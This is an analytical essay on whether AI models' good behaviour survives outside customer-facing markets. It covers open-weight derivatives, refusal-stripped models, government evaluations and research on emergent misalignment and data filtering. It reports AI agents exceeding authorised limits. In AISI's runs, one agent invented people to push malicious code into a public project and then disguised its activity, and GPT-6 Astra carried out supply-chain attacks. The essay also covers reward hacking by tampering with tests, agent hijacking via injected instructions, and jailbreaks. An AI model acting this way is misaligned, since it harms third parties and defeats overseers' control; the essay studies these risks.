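The Apertus team hears little from the people who run its model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has the same problem on a much larger scale. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and sell the result. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though other models were better at some of them.

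### The first derivatives

DeepSeek made some derivatives itself. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), and DeepSeek's instructions for running it assume 16 data-centre chips. For people with less hardware, the company used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. It prepared about 800,000 examples with R1's help and fine-tuned six models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, reports the distilled models' performance in mathematics, science and programming.

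Two companies trained each of the six distilled models. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama version recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the mistake could come from Meta's original training or from the examples DeepSeek later trained it on.

R1 may have picked up some of its behaviour from a competitor's models. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train V3-Base, the model underneath R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not include them on purpose. A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Either way, behaviour that OpenAI trained into a product for its own customers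 could appear in a model whose users have never dealt with OpenAI.

### A version that answers questions about China

Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1, but the model avoided questions about Chinese politics or repeated the Chinese government's position. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing this bias and censorship. In February 2025 it released an altered version named R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

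According to *R1 1776*, an entry in the AI tool directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained the model on direct answers and the reasoning that led to them.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples about sensitive subjects, according to its model card, the page that describes the model to people who may download it. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. In Perplexity's tests of mathematics and reasoning, R1 1776 did about as well as the original R1. The card reports no test of how the model handles requests for help with crimes, although fine-tuning for one purpose can weaken refusals of other kinds of request.

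Market discipline worked well here without DeepSeek's help. Perplexity could see the fault, had customers who would dislike it, and had the weights needed to fix it. It then published the repaired model for anyone to use. A student in mainland China cannot get a full answer about Tiananmen Square from any legally operating chatbot, but a company elsewhere can use a Chinese model to build one that gives it.

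DeepSeek did not adopt the repair in its own models. It released an updated R1, R1-0528, in May 2025. In December, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek presumably knew about Perplexity's version, which had been in the news, but it had little reason to copy the change because it still had to comply with Chinese rules.

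Updates do not automatically reach derivatives either. In November 2025, the page for R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads over the previous month. Perplexity's model was still based on the January weights, although DeepSeek had since published newer ones.

### Versions with the refusals removed

Third parties alter open-weight models to refuse almost nothing, and usually label the result "uncensored" or "abliterated". These versions resemble the helpful-only models that laboratories keep for their testers, except that anyone can download them.

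In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University examined 8,608 repositories, the online folders where people publish models. He also tested 20 representative altered models with requests such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. Versions with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied at least as often as those with 70 billion. Over half of the models he identified came in a format designed for consumer hardware.

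The number of repositories doesn't show how many people use such models, or even how many distinct models there are, since one maker may upload the same model in several sizes. It is also hard to find out what people do with them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, says the biggest obstacle to studying these models is finding them in use. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that the models' developers cannot monitor what people ask.

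In April 2026, members of Congress watched a demonstration of such models. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that the frightening part was how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market". Most of it is easier to get than he suggested, because its makers publish it openly.

For the maker of an uncensored model, a harmful answer to a harmful request shows that the alteration worked. People who download it may complain that it still refuses too much, and the maker may well respond. This feedback pushes the model towards complying more.

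### How Cursor's model turned out to come from Kimi

The maker of a derivative may also prefer not to mention the original. Anysphere, the American company behind the popular coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.

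Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Anysphere itself later told the House committees' investigators about the model's origin, so all the parties agree on it.

Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Cursor had only renamed the model, but it doesn't show customers how much of the model's behaviour came from Moonshot, because habits formed by a small amount of early training can persist through a lot of later training.

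Cursor was more open about its next version, Composer 2.5. *Cursor* (Chowdhry, 2026), an article on the model's May launch, mentions that it was built from Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was by then training new models from scratch on hardware owned by SpaceX. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. Anysphere has since told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Moonshot may therefore lose a prominent user for reasons unrelated to how Kimi behaves.

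Suppose Composer 2 had deleted a programmer's folder, as the coding assistant did in the earlier example. She would have complained to Cursor, which could have retrained the model and had good reason to. Before the model's origin became public, she would not have known to complain to Moonshot. She might also have switched to another product that used Kimi K2.5 and run into the same fault.

### What a licence requires and what a family tree records

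Most open-weight licences impose few conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to keep the original copyright notice and the text of the licence. A company can meet that condition by including a file that few customers will open, and it need not mention DeepSeek in the product's name or advertising. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, also requires people to mark the files they have changed.

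Some developers want more visible credit. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the model before K2.5, requires a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. A private contract, like the one Moonshot described with Cursor, can replace such a condition. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of a derivative to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek named one of its small models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reveals the origin but doesn't put "Llama" first. These rules protect the original developer's credit but don't require anyone to tell the developer about faults.

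On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, uploaders can name a derivative's original model in a field called "base_model". The site uses these entries to draw a family tree. In November 2025 the tree listed R1 1776 among 285 fine-tuned versions of R1. R1 1776 had 25 derivatives of its own: 11 fine-tuned versions, 12 compressed ones, one merger with another model and one adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Perplexity had tested its own release, but any of those 25 derivatives might behave differently.

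A merged model can have several parents. TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, combined three by simple arithmetic:

R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324)

RakutenAI-3.0 is a Japanese model, and the subtraction is meant to isolate what Rakuten added to DeepSeek's model. If a weight is 0.50 in DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 0.53 in RakutenAI-3.0, TylorShine adds the difference, 0.03, to the same weight in R1-0528, so 0.48 becomes 0.51. TylorShine does this for every weight, hoping to get R1's reasoning with better Japanese. The "base_model" field lists all three source models. If the merged model misbehaves in a way that none of them does, it would be hard to blame DeepSeek, which made two of them, or Rakuten.

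Records of which models derive from which depend on what uploaders choose to declare. The Japanese company Rakuten launched RakutenAI-3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some money from a government programme. In the development section of its model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" and its own data, research and engineering. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who looked at the configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights, found that it named DeepSeek V3. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC says that Rakuten also removed DeepSeek's licence file and later added a notice. KOCPC calls the model a repackaged DeepSeek V3, but a matching configuration file shows only that the two models have the same design. Finding out how much Rakuten changed would require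 comparing the weights.

Qwen seems to have the most derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face in March 2026, with over 100,000 derivatives. That figure includes only derivatives that people published and labelled. Many of these may be abandoned experiments, and a company that alters Qwen for its own use may never upload the result.

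### What the government testers found

CAISI has given DeepSeek's models more outside testing than most developers' models receive. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them.

The differences in security were larger. The testers tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of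 wording a request to get past refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The US government wanted to show that American AI was better. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that American AI "dominates", and President Trump had ordered the work in his AI plan. But CAISI's later evaluations also include findings in the Chinese models' favour, which makes them easier to trust. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), the centre committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, further than DeepSeek's own tests suggested, but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

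CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Later that month it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Published | Capability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English |
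| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Not part of the published results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests; never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

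GLM-5.2 would build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, if the request did not sound malicious. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded, but when an automated system kept inventing new attacks, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models.

One would expect market discipline to produce this combination of results. A business whose assistant gets hijacked will complain to its supplier, while the victim of an exploit usually has no relationship with the supplier. Z.ai sells AI services and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has customers to worry about. But this is one model, and many people who want help with exploits are trying to protect their own systems, so Z.ai may have decided that the help was worth giving.

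In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American products with the filters the public gets, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may put around its own service. This fairly tests what a person who downloads the weights will get, but it doesn't show which developer gave its model the better disposition. CAISI also did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it warns that its results show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts. A company that uses someone else's altered version would therefore learn only a little about that version from these results.

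Timing matters more for open-weight models than for others because a developer cannot withdraw them once they are released. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but the results stayed inside the government for months. For Kimi K3, the two institutes published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A warning then could still lead to a fix that every later user would receive.

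### Who gets the complaint

Airbnb shows how market discipline can work without the original developer. It runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

If the assistant gives a guest the wrong cancellation deadline, the guest notices when the refund fails to arrive, complains to Airbnb, and can book elsewhere next time. Airbnb has a strong reason to retrain the model, and it can do so because it has the conversation and the weights. All four conditions hold, but only between the guest and Airbnb; Alibaba will not hear about the mistake unless Airbnb reports it.

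Alibaba would not lose a sale either. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, even though DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

The developers still have reasons to care what their users think. Luong argues that wide adoption of Chinese open models helps their developers improve them, which leads to more adoption. Some developers also want to charge for their work later. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that hopes to charge Airbnb in two years would have more reason to respond to its complaints now, but Airbnb would lose some of the freedom that made the model attractive.

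The original developer of a model can be blamed for how others use it even when it earns nothing from that use. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker chose the targets and someone had built the tool, but DeepSeek's is the name most readers will recognise. The US government has also barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, in an order it made public in October.

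A developer whose name does not appear on a derivative is less exposed to blame for its faults. If Rakuten's model had failed badly on launch day, Rakuten would probably have taken most of the blame at first. People may also wrongly blame DeepSeek for something that a stranger added to its weights. Because blame does not reliably fall on whoever could have prevented the fault, reputation gives developers a weaker reason to be careful than it would if people knew where each fault came from.

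### What users get from open weights

Open weights also make it easier to trace the source of a fault. If R1 1776 gives a bad answer, anyone with enough hardware can put the same question to R1. If both models make the same mistake, R1 1776 probably inherited it, and if only R1 1776 does, Perplexity's training is the likelier cause. Nobody outside Cursor can run the same comparison on Composer 2, because Cursor keeps its weights private. CAISI, Sokhansanj and the people who read Rakuten's configuration file could all investigate without a developer's permission.

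Users also have more choice in some ways. A customer who dislikes how one company hosts R1 can get the same model from another, or run it at home, and no supplier can force an update on it or cut it off. Switching to a different model is harder. DoorDash estimated it would take six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

Developers of open models also compete for attention. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 per cent as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 per cent as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Good conduct probably doesn't explain this. Kimi was much less censored in English than in Chinese and did better than R1 on every capability test that CAISI listed. R1 became famous around the world within days of its release, which probably explains more of the difference.

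Many people who alter a model want something reasonable. Perplexity's customers wanted straight answers about China. A company that tests its clients' defences may need a model that will write an attack, and a novelist may be tired of one that refuses to describe a murder. For these users, a derivative can behave better than the original because it does what they legitimately need.

Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, an idea it describes as a "name and shame" campaign. Under such a requirement, Cursor's users would have learned about its use of Kimi without having to investigate. But the requirement would treat R1 and R1 1776 alike, even though Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove R1's political censorship.

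Disclosure would do even less about uncensored models, whose makers usually advertise both the original model and the alteration. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 per cent of providers of such models account for over 60 per cent of the downloads. Pressure on these top providers would have to come from the sites that host the models or from the law, because the people who download them are getting what they want.

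## Does behaviour trained for the market carry over?

People who publish uncensored derivatives set out to remove a model's refusals, but most organisations that run a model beyond the reach of ordinary customers have no such aim. The optimist can reasonably reply that some of the fixes that paying customers prompted are in the weights, so an intelligence agency or a laboratory that runs the same weights should get the same good behaviour, even if nobody there ever complains.

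The reply depends on what else changes when a model leaves the market. The coding assistant that learned to ask before deleting files could meet any of these changes:

- New setting: its developer puts it to work for days on internal experiments. The weights and filters stay the same, but no customer ever gave it tasks like these.
- Missing safeguards: an agency copies the weights to a closed network and leaves behind the filter that blocked dangerous commands.
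- Altered weights: a software company fine-tunes the model on its own code.

Deployments that escape market discipline often differ from commercial ones in several ways at once. Claude Gov, for example, is used for secret work, has a safeguard that only records risk scores, and went through training that commercial Claude did not.

### The same model in a new setting

Developers now train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes get a high mark without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a customer who paid for a working program would object to it.

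In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in the company's production training had made models misbehave more widely. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on prompts that resembled chat. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared in tests that looked like chat, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier effect remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

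That percentage is a share of the misbehaviour seen before the safety training, so a model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic tests would still misbehave in up to 14 afterwards. A developer who looked only at the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

This is probably the most direct evidence against the optimist's reply, because the experiment used a commercial developer's own training and the kind of safety training that makes a chatbot fit to sell. But Anthropic deliberately studied models that had learned to cheat, so we can't infer from the result how often a Claude model on sale misbehaves.

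The distinction between chat and agentic work also doesn't match the distinction between market and non-market uses, because many programmers pay for coding agents and complain when an agent cheats. Still, safety training improved behaviour mainly in situations that resembled the training. Customers complain mostly about common tasks with visible results, and a month of unsupervised research or a summary of secret reports may differ from those tasks as much as agentic work differed from chat.

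MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a partial remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model is then meant to learn to cheat when it has permission, without learning to disregard what people want in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

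Their own experiments suggest that the remedy can hide some of the problem. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so. With no prompt, or a harmless variation of the training prompt, its answers to unrelated questions stayed acceptable. With the exact training prompt, 11.6 per cent of those answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning along with the answers greatly reduced the rate. In Anthropic's production training, the model learns from its own attempts and reasons in writing, so the remedy may work better there than in these small experiments.

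Some good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings. The UK's AISI had four Claude models work as agents on safety research and gave them credible chances to undermine it quietly. None sabotaged the work unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. Very few customers do safety research, so the models can hardly have learned this restraint from customers' complaints about such work. The finding doesn't rule out other kinds of bad work. OpenAI's staff caught GPT-6 Astra doing safety research poorly, with no sign that it planned sabotage.

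### The same model without its safeguards

OpenAI says it protects against misuse for hacking by training the model to refuse, running classifiers around it, and looking for abuse afterwards. A tester who switches off the classifiers can see what the model attempts without them.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs from July in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools. To AISI's surprise, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

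In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

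Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and accounted for 43 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

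AISI accepts some of the blame because it misconfigured some tasks, which misled the agent into treating them as impossible to solve within the intended limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Yet some agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

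One of AISI's explanations bears on the optimist's reply. AISI said it had omitted an instruction to leave outsiders alone because earlier models with alignment training had not clearly needed one. It had therefore relied on trained good behaviour to carry over into a hacking exercise, and in most runs that behaviour did carry over.

AISI then turned the incident into a planned test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). This time, language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so no agent could reach a real person. AISI again switched off the classifiers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. AISI counted how often a model completed such an attack against something outside the exercise.

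In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave that model fewer runs. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that some runs used up their budget partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

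Astra often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A paying customer would want an assistant to ask before doing something drastic, and would usually say no to this request. The habit of asking had carried over into the simulation, but it protects people only if someone is there to give a sensible answer, and in long unattended runs there may be nobody.

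AISI thinks the main weakness of the September test is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model might be bolder if it treats the targets as imaginary, or more careful if it treats the exercise as an exam. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Neither test compared the model's behaviour with how it behaves in ordinary paid work, or in the same exercise with its classifiers on. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour. Perhaps the model on sale has the same disposition and the safeguards stop customers from seeing it, much as a filter on delete commands would hide a coding assistant's carelessness. Or perhaps a difficult hacking exercise brings out conduct that would almost never appear in office work, with or without classifiers. AISI changed the setting and the safeguards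 together, so its results don't show which explanation is right. AISI's newest published test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), measures hacking ability, again with the safeguards off.

OpenAI's tests put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. It also says in Astra's system card that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent.

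OpenAI was launching Astra and had an incentive to emphasise the tests where it improved, while AISI had built its test around a failure that earlier models had shown. Both sets of results could still be right, because a developer that works hard on the faults its users encounter may produce a model that is much better on those and worse on a rarer one. On this evidence, staying within authorised limits looks more like a collection of habits than one general disposition, and a developer can improve some of those habits without improving the rest.

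### What fine-tuning can undo

Changing a model's weights can also make it lose good behaviour, even if the person changing them does not intend this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant's code always contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Outside programming, the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the training examples had contained nothing of the kind.

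Two control groups helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure answers also did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The misalignment seemed to come from examples of an assistant giving people something harmful without telling them.

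Dubiński and colleagues, four of whom worked on the original study, report that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of ordinary test questions. The rate rose to 65 per cent when the questions were worded like the programming tasks. They then tried several ways of making the training less harmful and tested each model with and without this wording.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training |
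|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | GPT-4o | Close to zero | 0.3% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | GPT-4.1 | Close to zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Close to zero | 0.4% |

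The cues differ between experiments, so the last column does not rank the methods. An ordinary test could miss the problem almost entirely. Mixing in a small amount of good data made the models look aligned, but they still showed the same broad misbehaviour when asked to format their answers like code. Even a mixture with 5 per cent insecure code had some effect.

The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of these were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

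Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old records, and one ward's records contain bad advice that nobody has noticed. The model might pass every general test but give similarly bad advice when a question resembles that ward's records. The hospital wouldn't know to test for this, because it doesn't know which records are bad. The original developer, which has never seen the records, would be even less likely to find the fault.

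Later work has reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller open-weight models trained on bad advice, in models that reason in writing, and in models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. *(Some) natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in non-production RL*, a 2026 study, found some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training.

The damage varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried to avoid the broad damage by changing the pace of learning, but no schedule clearly preserved better behaviour while teaching the narrow task equally well. If the predictions improve, a developer might be able to tell people who plan to alter its model which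 questions to check.

Most of the damage is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of further training on good examples could restore a model's alignment. The last row of the table supports this, since 10,000 good examples left misaligned answers at about 0.4 per cent even with the cue. That is still around ten times the rate without the cue, and the remaining misaligned answers could matter in a system that answers millions of questions. Most users, though, would find it hard to tell a repaired model from one that never needed repair.

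These experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning, which Dubiński and colleagues call a toy setting, and data that the researchers chose for being bad. Ordinary adaptation may do much less harm. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a finding by Plaut that safety training in agents persists through later training for helpfulness. But the balance between safety and helpfulness worked differently in agents than in chat, so good results from a chatbot may not predict what the same training does to an agent.

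### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Someone who wants a model without refusals can usually get one with little extra training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could undo existing protections with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights. As an explanation, it cites Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities underneath in place. On this account, a model that refuses to explain something dangerous still has the knowledge to explain it, and further training makes that knowledge available again.

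O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to prevent a model from acquiring such knowledge. Before training, they searched hundreds of millions of documents for terms associated with biological weapons. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text, and compared them.

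The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the main training.

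The results for harmless fine-tuning matter more for ordinary users. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a leading protection of the other kind, quickly stopped working. The filtered models still lacked the biology that had been filtered out. A company that adapted a model to its own documents could remove circuit breaking by accident, but it could not easily teach the model biology that the documents did not contain.

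Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the answer if someone gives it a scientific paper that contains it or lets it search for one. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods worked well together, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Adding text to a model's training has been less successful than removing it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on invented documents containing false information about biological threats, and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on invented documents also failed to protect models against the wider misbehaviour that comes with reward hacking.

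O'Brien and colleagues made models' ignorance hard to reverse, but ignorance is only a small part of what customers value in a model. A developer can remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data, but it is hard to think of documents whose removal would make a model ask before deleting files or report its mistakes honestly. The models in the study were not chatbots and had no trained behaviour of this kind to lose. Customers also have little reason to demand that training data be filtered, since filtering mostly protects strangers. Developers would be more likely to adopt it because of public pressure, law or their own judgement.

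### What persists, and the comparison that is missing

The optimist's reply is strongest when an organisation runs the same weights on work that resembles what customers do. An agency that uses a commercial model to draft ordinary letters will probably get a well-behaved assistant, even if the developer never sees the letters. Removing the filters should make little difference, because they would rarely have intervened.

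Agents seem less reliably restrained when they have a hard goal, a lot of time and little supervision, and such tasks are common inside laboratories. A model moved to a closed network keeps its refusals, but a determined person can remove them. Careless fine-tuning can damage much more than refusals. I expect most deployed models that are fine-tuned on decent data to keep most of their original behaviour, though there is less evidence for this than for the damage bad data can do.

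None of these experiments isolates the market's contribution. Developers have reasons besides customers to give their commercial models safety training, so even perfect behaviour on a closed network would not prove that customers had caused it. To test for the market's effect, a developer could make two copies of a model that is about to go on sale. One copy would receive all the later fixes prompted by customers' complaints, while the other would receive the same amount of further training without them. The developer would then give both copies matched tasks, some from ordinary paid work and some from a setting without customers, and run each task with the safeguards on and off.

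Suppose the fixes cut the share of runs with careless actions from 10 to 2 per cent in paid work, and from 10 to 6 per cent in the setting without customers. Half of the improvement would have carried over. The developer would need about 700 independent runs of each copy in the setting without customers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the four-point drop there. AISI's July exercise had 122 runs across seven models, and some of those runs influenced one another.

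The developer could then fine-tune both copies on the same harmless data and repeat the tests to see how much of the improvement survives ordinary fine-tuning. An outside evaluator could design the tasks and grade the results, but only the developer has the unfinished weights and knows which fixes were made in response to complaints.

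## How much AI use escapes customer feedback

If little AI use escapes customer feedback, it matters less whether good behaviour carries over to that use. One can roughly estimate the amount, but the estimate depends on whether one counts people, text, computing power or the harm a mistake could do.

Military use of AI is tiny when measured by the number of users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that about half a million people were using GenAI.mil almost every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the Pentagon's daily users equal about 0.05 per cent of that number. AI laboratories have even fewer people. Anthropic employed about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its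 S-1*.

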